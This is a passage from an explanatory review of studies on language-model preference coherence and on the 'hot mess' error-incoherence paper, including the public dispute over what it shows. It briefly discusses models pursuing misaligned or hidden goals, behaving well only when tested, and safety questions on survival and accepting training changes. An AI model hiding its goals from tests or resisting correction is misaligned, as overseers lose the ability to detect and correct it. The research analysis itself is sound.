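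GPT-4o's utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the questions after long software logs.

Gambles are a harder test because the expected-utility property restricts the sizes of utilities as well as their order. The team had models compare ordinary outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and used the answers to calculate a utility for each gamble. As models grew, this utility came closer to the average utility of the gamble's possible results. The same happened when the question didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average of the utilities of wins by individual candidates.

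These are all answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, so the fitted utilities predict open answers to some extent. But a model at that level still names a lower-ranked option in a large minority of cases, which is a lot for a system expected to maximise utility.

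One of the study's own results points the other way. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and worked out how fast the value of money fell with waiting. For larger models, a hyperbolic curve fitted increasingly well and an exponential curve increasingly badly. Hyperbolic discounting leads to changes of mind. Suppose the value of a sum is

value = amount / (1 + 0.2 × months of delay)

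Then $1,000 now beats $1,150 in a month, which is worth $958 now. But $1,000 in 12 months is worth $294 and $1,150 in 13 months is worth $319, so the larger sum is preferred when both payments are a year further away. Someone with these preferences plans to wait for the larger sum but, a year later, takes the smaller one. An exponential discounter never reverses like this. The team did not observe the reversal, because the experiment only offered choices between now and later, but it follows from the fitted curve. Still, the curve suggests that larger models may be getting more consistent in one respect while reproducing a familiar human inconsistency in another.

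### Stated choices and choices that lead to work

People don't always do what they say they would, so economists distinguish stated preferences from the ones people reveal through choices with consequences. The preferences Mazeika and colleagues collected were stated ones, because the models did not receive the options they chose.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models from ten providers pairs of options. (This is a different team from the one that attacked KataGo.) Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then carried it out in the same reply. In one experiment the options were questions to answer, with 180 taken from Quora and 20 created by the team to invite the kind of writing models produce when they can write about anything. In a second experiment the options were professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers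 44 occupations. The team cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles. A general index of capability had a correlation of −0.67 with the cycle rate, on a logarithmic scale, and accounts for about 45% of the variation between models. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with newer models, new material and a different kind of choice. Preferences also became stronger with capability (a correlation of 0.51), which may again explain some of the fall in cycles.

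It is debatable how much these choices matter to a model. It has to use its reply to do the task it names, but that is a drawback only if it would rather have done something else. A third experiment gives some reason to think that models take account of the work ahead when they choose. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Among jobs with the same output lengths, they usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was dull, such as converting temperatures, than when it was inventive, such as writing metaphors. This gap also grew with capability. Models could have picked up the habit from people's complaints about dull work, but it would still affect what they do.

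Other studies find a weaker link between preferences and behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) compared revealed with stated preferences and found only moderate internal coherence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' work by using their preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect.

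That second result matters for the claim that coherent preferences amount to goals. An employee who prefers a large bonus to a small one will often work harder for it. If a model consistently ranks one reward above another but works equally hard for either, its ranking is weak evidence of what it will try to bring about. The model may already be doing its best, or may not treat the promised reward as real, and either explanation would be less damaging to the claim. Even so, a good fit between a utility function and a model's answers is not enough to show that the model will act to raise that utility.

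### When the order of the options decides

Language models often choose an option partly because of its position in the question. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to give one letter. They support this by showing that averaging the two orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 ties, made utility functions fit many models' choices much better.

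The interpretation is convincing for this example, but three sums don't show how wide a range of sums GPT-4o would treat as tied with the car. Suppose it also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. It would then be indifferent between the car and $3,000, and between the car and $3,500, while presumably preferring $3,500 to $3,000. No utility function fits those preferences exactly, because they contain a gap like the one between the mountain and seaside holidays.

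Averaging also removes a real inconsistency from the results. The order of two options doesn't affect their value, just as rotating a chessboard without pawns doesn't affect the value of the position. Fluri and colleagues counted it as a failure when Leela scored a rotated board differently. Averaging Leela's scores over all the rotations first would have removed that failure. A comparison between the two studies would therefore favour the language models unless it used averaging for both systems or for neither.

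Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and did not average over orders when they counted cycles. In their results, a model that always chose the first option would appear to choose at random, whereas averaging would make it appear indifferent.

Some models were strongly biased by the order of the options. On GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option over an equally attractive second one by 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second option, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, leaned towards the first. Larger models did not always have smaller biases. Llama 3.3 70B had a much larger bias on the Quora questions than Llama 3.1 8B did.

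The researchers repeated their analysis without the models whose bias was so strong that the favored option would win an even contest at least 76% of the time. On the Quora questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.13). On GDPval, with 13 models, the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

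Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle caused by position is still incoherent. That is reasonable for measuring how predictable a model's choices are. The filtered results are more relevant to whether more capable models have a more orderly ranking of tasks, and they support that trend only weakly.

Another way to isolate the bias is to offer two identical options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). When both portfolios were the same, an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time and score 1 on their index. Nine of the 12 scored below 0.1, so they nearly always chose the same letter.

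Favouring the first option listed does no harm when the options are identical, but it could decide the choice between two nearly equal ones. A seller who knew that a purchasing agent had this bias would have a good reason to be listed first.

After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that models' choices were highly transitive. On their transitivity index, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Random choices would score 0.5. The scores can't be compared directly with Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rate, because the index covers only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the three portfolios in each triple were in random order, a score of 0.957 would mean cycles in about 1.5% of all triples, and Haiku's score would mean about 5%.

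### Why a stable ranking can fail a stricter test

Ajayi and colleagues' results from the seven-rung ladders they built seem to contradict this. A model passes a ladder only if each rung does at least as well as the one below it against the same fixed statement. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations and averaged 59.5%. If the steps were independent, that average would mean a rung did worse than the one below it at about 8% of steps.

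The models understood the ladders. When they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one between 91% and 99% of the time. Their preferences were less consistent when they compared the rungs with something else.

Some of these dips are true cycles. A model might prefer the fifth rung to the fourth, the fourth to the fixed statement, and the fixed statement to the fifth. But if the fourth rung beats the fixed statement 84% of the time and the fifth beats it 73% of the time, the model still prefers both rungs to the statement, so there is no cycle.

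The Thurstonian formula itself allows such a dip. Take the following values:

| Option | Mean utility | Variance | Chance of beating the fixed statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed statement | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Fourth rung | 1.0 | 0.5 | Φ(1.0 / 1) ≈ 84% |
| Fifth rung | 1.2 | 3.5 | Φ(1.2 / 2) ≈ 73% |

The fifth rung has a higher mean than the fourth and beats it 54% of the time, so the ranking is perfectly transitive. But the fifth rung's utility is also more uncertain, and this larger variance moves its win rate against the fixed statement towards 50%. A language model that matched the Thurstonian formula exactly could therefore get a perfect score for its ranking on Mazeika and colleagues' measure and still fail the ladder test.

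So the two studies can both be right about the same model. Mazeika and colleagues show that most of its choices fit one ranking. Ajayi and colleagues show that improving an option doesn't always make the model more likely to choose it. Requiring that it always does is stricter than requiring a utility function for definite choices, but sensible for a system that people have to rely on. People would not expect an AI purchasing agent to become less likely to accept an offer when the offer improves.

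Buchanan and Foster test a different requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They add a third portfolio, C, that is worse than both A and B in return and risk. Its presence should not change how strongly a model favours A over B. If D is the change in the logarithm of the odds of A against B, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. When C is added, it chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The odds of A over B have halved to 2 to 1, and the score is 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. A still ranks above B, so a test for cycles alone would not detect the inconsistency.

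Most models did much worse on this test than on transitivity, and in some families the larger model did worse than the smaller:

| Models (smaller / larger) | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B / 14B | 0.957 / 0.983 | 0.644 / 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / 70B | 0.994 / 1.000 | 0.920 / 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini / GPT-4o | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.586 / 0.301 |

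The larger models scored at least as well as the smaller ones on keeping a ranking, but worse on ignoring an irrelevant option. The second score also depends on how strongly a model responds to differences in general, and the same disturbance lowers it more for a model that responds more strongly. In the fitted formula, with risk held fixed, an extra percentage point of expected return changed the log-odds by 0.311 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.632 for the larger. If the third portfolio disturbed both models' choices by the equivalent of two percentage points of return, the smaller model would score 0.70 and the larger 0.44.

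The average scores imply a rough size for the disturbance in each model. It is nearly equal in the two Qwen models, at about 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points of return. It falls from about 4.1 points in the smaller Llama model to 3.0 in the larger, but rises from about 1.8 to 4.5 in the GPT-4o models. On this adjusted measure, model size has no consistent effect.

### Reasoning against size

Ajayi and colleagues argue that scale does not produce coherence. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4 Mini, the middle model in its family, passed more ladders than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed 60.0% of ladders without reasoning, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

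Reasoning made a larger difference within that family. The table shows the pass rate for each model tested with and without reasoning. It also shows the share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend, meaning that the model chose the ladder's statement more often as the rungs improved.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
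| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning, the pass rate rose for five of the six models and fell for GLM-4.5, but the share of clear trends fell for all six. One likely explanation is that reasoning produced more flat curves, which pass the ladder test automatically. Of all 16 configurations, Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the lowest share of clear trends.

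A flat curve may be sensible. If the fixed statement describes a catastrophe, a model should prefer every rung to it. But a model that ignored the differences between rungs would produce the same curve. The models ranked the rungs correctly when they compared them directly, so Ajayi and colleagues can rule out complete ignorance of those differences. The pass rate alone, though, doesn't show how much of the gain from reasoning comes from weighing the rungs better and how much from giving the same answer whatever the rung. Calculating the pass rate only on curves that rise somewhere would help to separate the two.

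Reasoning may also reduce the effect of order. In Wang and colleagues' Quora experiment, the average position bias of reasoning models was less than half that of non-reasoning models, and on GDPval it was about a quarter. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table, because it is between different models and the reasoning models tended to be more capable. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, but they also changed the prompt.

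The evidence against an effect of scale is weaker than the evidence for some effect of reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues compared only three sizes of GPT-5.4, and they suggest that developers may have trained the smaller ones to imitate a larger one (distillation), in which case Mini could have inherited its preferences. They also tested no very weak models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' appendix lists models with as few as half a billion parameters, which may struggle to understand the questions. Consistency could rise quickly as models become able to follow the task and then level off, which would explain both teams' results.

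### Scale or better training

Larger and more capable models are usually also newer, and developers have improved their training methods over time. In Wang and colleagues' data, the cycle rate correlated at −0.69 with a model's release date, about as strongly as with the capability index. Twenty models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

Mazeika and colleagues tested models that developers had already trained to act as assistants, so their trend could reflect better post-training as well as larger pre-trained models. Testing pre-trained models of several sizes would help separate these explanations. Ajayi and colleagues included only one pre-trained model, the base version of GLM-4.5, and they scored it differently, which may explain part of its low pass rate. They also describe its results inconsistently, reporting a trend in the wrong direction in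 an appendix but a rising trend in 87.4% of comparisons in the main results. This one model is not enough to conclude that post-training creates coherence.

Post-training can change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have specified levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer like a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But it named its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%, so these answers followed its new ranking a little less closely than they had followed the old one.

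Pre-training text is the other likely source of the trend. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across developers, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Wang and colleagues found that models broadly agreed on which kinds of questions they preferred to answer. Both findings are consistent with the trend coming from the training text rather than from selection for competence.

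The ranking also depends on the character a model plays. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various US politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

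## Whether language models' errors become less consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested language models for incoherence by giving each model the same tasks many times and checking whether it failed in the same way each time. On tasks that took more reasoning, the failures varied more from run to run. The effect of model size was mixed, and part of it may come from how the measure works.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

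Suppose the right answer to a question is a number, y, and a model's answer, f, varies from run to run around an average, m. The miss in any one run is

y − f = (y − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(y − m)(m − f). Over many runs m − f averages zero, so the cross term disappears:

E[(y − f)²] = (y − m)² + E[(m − f)²]

error = bias² + variance

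If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias² of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 in half its runs and 13 in the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Both models have a total error of 9, but only the first makes the same mistake every time.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

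Statisticians usually use this split to study a training method, by training many models and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead run the same trained model repeatedly. The sampled words vary between runs, and in some tests the example questions in the prompt also vary.

### How accuracy affects the measure

The Brier score extends squared error to multiple-choice questions. It treats an answer as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences from the correct list. On a two-option question, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1² + 1² = 2. A model that is right in a share p of its runs then has

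error = 2(1 − p)

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p

| Runs with the right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Here the models differ in error-incoherence only because they differ in accuracy. They have the same variance, but the better model has much less bias, so variance makes up a larger share of its small remaining error.

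Over a whole test with two options per question, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would get a question right on a second run, if the question is chosen by picking one of its wrong answers at random. A model that gets half its answers right scores 0 if it always passes half the questions and always fails the rest, and 0.5 if it passes every question half the time.

With four options, a model's wrong answers can also differ from one another. At 10% accuracy, error-incoherence is 0.1 if the model always makes the same mistake and 0.4 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. At 90% accuracy, it is always between 0.9 and 0.93. So a model that is usually right on a question can't have low error-incoherence on that question.

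The paper's main multiple-choice results use a different score, for which this identity need not hold. The team asked the leading models to state a probability for each option, and scored each run by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right one. Suppose a question has two options, and two runs give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their errors are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. To find the bias, the team takes the geometric mean of the two runs' probabilities for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. The right option then has a probability of 0.66, so the bias is 0.41. The remaining 0.24 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.24/0.65, or 0.37.

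A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right option in every run has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though it always favours the right answer.

The paper describes asking for probabilities only from its three leading models. The Qwen3 models, which supply its main results on size, apparently gave single letters. For single letters, the logarithmic score makes the link with accuracy even closer. Because the team replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number to keep the logarithms finite, nearly all of the error counts as variance whenever the right option is the model's most common answer. On a two-option question, variance's share of the error is about 0.11 for a model that is right 10% of the time and about 1 for a model that is right 90% of the time.

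### Models and tasks

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All are reasoning models, and the first three were among the leading ones in summer 2025, when the team did the work. The results compare language models only with one another, because the team tested no game-playing agents.

There were four kinds of task:

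- *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.
- *MMLU*, the general-knowledge test. To save computation, the team used 100 questions from each category, or 5,700 in all.
- *SWE-bench*, in which a model fixes reported faults in real software. The team used 500 tasks and allowed up to 250 messages and one hour for each.
- *Safety questions*, which ask a model about such things as its wish to survive or its willingness to accept changes to its training objectives.

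The models did each task at least 30 times. The GPQA and MMLU runs used ten sets of example questions, three times each. Some of the measured inconsistency can therefore come from changes in the examples rather than from chance.

On SWE-bench, the score depends on the unit tests that check the model's code. If a test passes in a share q of runs, its error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence is therefore q, which is exactly the model's accuracy on that test. For example, a test that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.8.

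The team also asked the safety questions without answer options. Bias is undefined for open answers because they have no single correct version, so the team turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the lists varied from run to run.

### Longer reasoning

The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. Models differed in starting level and slope. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest starting level and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. The Qwen3 models followed nearly the same line at every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

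On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run. The team chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data. The safety results were also noisier than the rest, and the paper shows only the multiple-choice sets with a noticeable trend. The claim that the pattern holds across all tasks is therefore a little too strong for the safety results.

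Accuracy can't explain the main trend, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer. If every question in a group were equally hard, lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose instead, which suggests that a model often repeats its quick mistakes. When a model reasons for a long time and still fails, it is more likely to give a different answer on the next attempt.

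One LessWrong commenter calls this result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind and that there is no reason to expect models to pursue wrong goals more often. But mistakes on hard tasks can be consistent. KataGo lost to the same ring of stones in game after game, and a language model could misremember a fact the same way every time. Researchers therefore have to measure whether harder tasks make mistakes more varied.

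Length and difficulty are correlated in this comparison, so the team also split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The result was the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by number of actions.

A second LessWrong critique offers another explanation for this result. For some questions, short arguments may make only one answer plausible, while longer arguments could make several plausible. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison holds difficulty fixed, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

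Uncertainty might also cause both the length and the variation. If a model notices a difficulty early in a run, it may reason for longer and be less sure what to conclude. Some evidence supports this: when the team told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence usually fell slightly. However, Hägele and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers lengthened models' reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied. Inserted words may not have the same effect as reasoning that a model extends by itself.

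The team looked for traces of this in Qwen3's reasoning by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared. On MMLU, questions where the word appeared more often had higher error-incoherence, which might reflect excessive self-checking. On GPQA there was no clear relation.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which compares repeated runs of the same model on long agent tasks, found a similar kind of failure. When the model solved a task in some runs but not others, the paper attributes the difference to random sampling, which occasionally takes a run away from the usual route to a solution. On tasks the model failed every time, it consistently took the wrong route. The paper suggests that fixing the consistent failures requires a better model, while fixing the intermittent ones requires better control over how the model carries out the task. Both kinds of failure can therefore be common in one system,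 and its average error-incoherence doesn't show how many tasks belong to each.

### Larger models

To measure the effect of size, the team grouped the questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared model sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors varied less from run to run than smaller models' errors. On the hardest, they tended to vary more, though the team describes the latter trend as noisy.

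Error-incoherence can rise while both kinds of error fall. Suppose a larger model halves the bias term and reduces the variance by a fifth:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Larger model | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The larger model has less bias and varies less from run to run, but variance makes up a larger share of its error. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern on the hardest questions, where bias fell with size about as fast as it did on other questions but variance fell much more slowly.

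They repeated the test with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to work step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size. RobertM, the LessWrong user who wrote *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

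The way the team scored unreadable answers makes these extra results harder to interpret. When a Gemma 3 or Llama 3 model failed to give an answer the software could read, the team treated it as giving every option the same probability. A model that failed this way in every run would have no variance, so its errors would look perfectly coherent. If smaller models fail this way more often, error-incoherence could rise with size just because larger models follow the answer format more often.

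Even without that problem, ordinary improvement could produce both of the main trends. On the simple two-option measure, if a small model gets each hard question right in 20% of runs and a large model does so in 60%, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Among 100 easy questions, two might have the wrong official answer, so that a good model fails them every time. If accuracy on each of the other 98 improves from 90% to 99%, error-incoherence falls from 0.75 to 0.33, because the two faulty questions then account for most of the errors. Error-incoherence moves in the same directions under the logarithmic score.

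Hägele and colleagues assume that every official answer is correct, and they don't show how much a few wrong ones would matter. The illustration doesn't make their measurements wrong. If a larger model's failures on hard questions are easier to fix by trying again, that is a fact about its reliability, but it is weak evidence that the model has become worse at pursuing a goal, because any system that went from usually failing to often succeeding would show the same change.

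*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports failures that look far more systematic. It studies benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, using problem templates in which the numbers can change. When the researchers ran models on every possible version of a template, the failures were concentrated on a small set of values. This concentration increased with more samples, because occasional slips mattered less relative to repeated failures.

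This and the hot mess findings can both be true because the two papers use different measures. The first measures which versions of a problem a model fails, and the second measures whether it fails the same version every time. Suppose a model always solves 990 versions out of 1,000 and solves the other ten in half its runs. All of its failures fall on 1% of the versions, yet its error-incoherence with two options would be 0.5. The failures that persist over many samples do have low error-incoherence, and they occurred on problems that were easy for the models, which agrees with Hägele and colleagues' result for larger models on easy questions.

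Across all the groups of questions, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. The larger models reasoned for about as long as the smaller ones, so the two effects are fairly separate. The team also compared pre-trained, instruction-trained and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but only on accuracy. These experiments therefore don't show how reward training affects the consistency of errors, which would be more relevant to a comparison with narrow agents.

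### Reasoning budgets and repeated attempts

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls roughly how much a model thinks before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between short and long runs of the same question. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets make models better at correcting their mistakes, but companies don't publish how their budgets work.

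Ensembling, which combines several attempts into one answer, is a more reliable remedy. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in batches of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to batch size, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. Bias, measured with the Brier score, stayed the same.

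The two-option example shows what this does to good and bad answers:

| Runs with the right answer | Attempts averaged | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 32 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 32 | 1.63 | 0.003 |

Averaging removes most of a model's error when the model is usually right. If the model is usually wrong, averaging makes it almost perfectly consistent but hardly more accurate, so lower error-incoherence is not an improvement in itself.

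Averaging also requires a task the system can attempt many times. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo that and try again. Hägele and colleagues argue that random errors tend to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. But an agent can correct some mistakes without starting over, for instance by running its code, reading the error message and changing the faulty line.

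### An optimiser with one goal

The team's last experiment used a far simpler system. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The surface is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl. The surface curves 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, which makes the search harder.

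The original program always takes a step of length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and the team kept a tenth of them for checking. Each transformer learned to predict the next step from a position written as a string of digits. The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

In the test, each network started from 4,096 different positions and took 2,048 steps from each, using its own predictions. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the end points spread. The networks always chose the most probable next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points, not random sampling.

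Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but they reduced bias much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of their error. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps. It levelled off earlier in the smaller networks because they stopped following the correct path and got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a network learns the right objective faster than it learns to pursue that objective reliably over many steps.

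The networks had one surface and one goal, so they were about as narrow as a system can be, yet variance still came to dominate their error as they grew. Generality therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it could make it stronger. This is evidence against the idea that language models have inconsistent errors because they do so many kinds of task.

But these networks were trained to copy each step of another program, so they were not narrow reinforcement-learning agents. Their training did not penalise them for ending in the wrong place. Rewarding an agent for its final position would have directly favoured correcting small errors before they built up.

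The original program may also explain some of the variance. If every step has length 0.005, the program can't stop at the bottom. On a line with its lowest point at 0, a search that starts at 1.002 reaches 0.002, steps to −0.003, and then alternates between those two points. Searches from other starting points end at slightly different places on either side of 0. Their average is close to the right answer, so nearly all of the remaining error is variance. A network that copied the program perfectly would have the same high error-incoherence. The paper does not separate this effect from the networks' own mistakes, so the size of the effect is unclear.

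RobertM objects that a small network's bias reflects a lack of ability. In his view, the network fails to reach the bottom because it can't follow the path, not because it is aiming for some other point. He concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replies in the comments that much recent progress in AI rests on trends that first appeared in toy systems and continued in large ones. He expects measured trends in the parts of error to be a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

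That is a fair defence of small experiments in general, but the trends he refers to concern total error. In Hägele and colleagues' results, the split between bias and variance changes with the difficulty of the question and differs between model families. A trend this unstable among existing language models is a poor basis for predictions about much more capable ones.

### The dispute over what the measure means

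RobertM mainly objects that the paper defines incoherence in a narrow technical way and then draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, although it almost never fails. He doesn't see why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with theirs. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

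Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model. But he thinks the first model would put people in a much better position, because any unwanted goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. He argues that a system's hidden goal would show up as bias, since the system would keep producing a particular outcome its developers did not want.

To reveal a hidden goal, tests must include situations in which that goal makes a difference, as the CoinRun levels did only after researchers moved the coin. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested could make just scattered, ordinary mistakes and still have a consistent unwanted goal, so low bias on a benchmark is evidence only about behavior on that benchmark.

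One commenter gives a better argument for taking the measure seriously. A system that is very good at reaching its goals but has the wrong goal would usually have no reason to behave differently from one run to the next, so its failures should be consistent. If a capable model's failures are mostly inconsistent, that is some evidence that it isn't such a system. The commenter considers this evidence weak, and the argument doesn't cover a system that hides its goal during tests.

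Sohl-Dickstein also answers RobertM's point that AI companies are working hard to build coherent optimisers. He says the companies are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. In his view, the open question is what an advanced system's failures will look like. He had earlier argued that optimisers are rare among dynamical systems. He accepts that the same is true of systems with any useful property, and says this was his point, since developers have to work for every such property.

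His claim about training pressure is doubtful. Hägele and colleagues cite work that describes self-improvement in language models as concentrating probability on good responses, which reduces variance. Users also notice when the same request works one day and fails the next, so companies have a reason to target inconsistency specifically.

RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis on the effect of size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of its experiments. Sohl-Dickstein says the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main summary. But those two are the 2023 survey of opinions and the imitation of an optimiser. The third, the only one that measures real language models, gave a mixed result. RobertM's reading is closer to the evidence on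 size. He also allows that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length, a finding Sohl-Dickstein calls extremely robust.

### How the claims changed

Another of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism and that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. This author suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency" and listed two related properties that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run resemble one another. A later forum post, *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, uses the narrower name and also describes the paper as studying only one of several meanings of coherence.

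The abstract changed little. The first version, which RobertM quotes, described how "incoherence" changes with model scale and expressed doubt that scale alone would eliminate it. The revised version uses "error-incoherence" in both places. It keeps the statement that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and the prediction that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, adds that the effect of scale depends on the task as well as the experiment.

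The team changed the accompanying blog post more. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for it, saying that he and his colleagues had written it much more hastily than the paper and that parts of it were sloppy. They originally claimed that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". In the revised post, they claim only that larger models don't reliably have less error-incoherence, and they describe the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They also added a paragraph explaining that their method needs a well-defined right answer and so can't measure much about open-ended or hidden goals.

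The revised paper keeps some of the stronger wording. A heading describes larger and more intelligent systems as "sometimes more incoherent", but the caption to the figure summarising the same results uses "often" instead of "sometimes".

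## Whether language model agents keep to one goal over long tasks

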